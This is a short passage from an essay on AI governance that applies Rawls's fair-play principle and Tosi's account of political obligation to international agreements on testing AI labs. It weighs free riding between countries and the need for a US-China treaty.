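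An agreement between governments would be fairer. Anthropic recommends that countries harmonise their rules, including the evidence they demand from labs, so that they do not compete by lowering their standards. Rawls allowed that nations can be parties to a common practice, so a country that relied on others' testing laws while exempting its own labs could be a free rider too. But there is no world government to make that country do its share, and Tosi concedes that fair play may explain how an authority keeps its power over people without explaining how it first acquires it. The United States and China would first have to consent to a treaty. Either one could then complain that the other was being unfair by stopping, but only after both had restrained their labs for a while.
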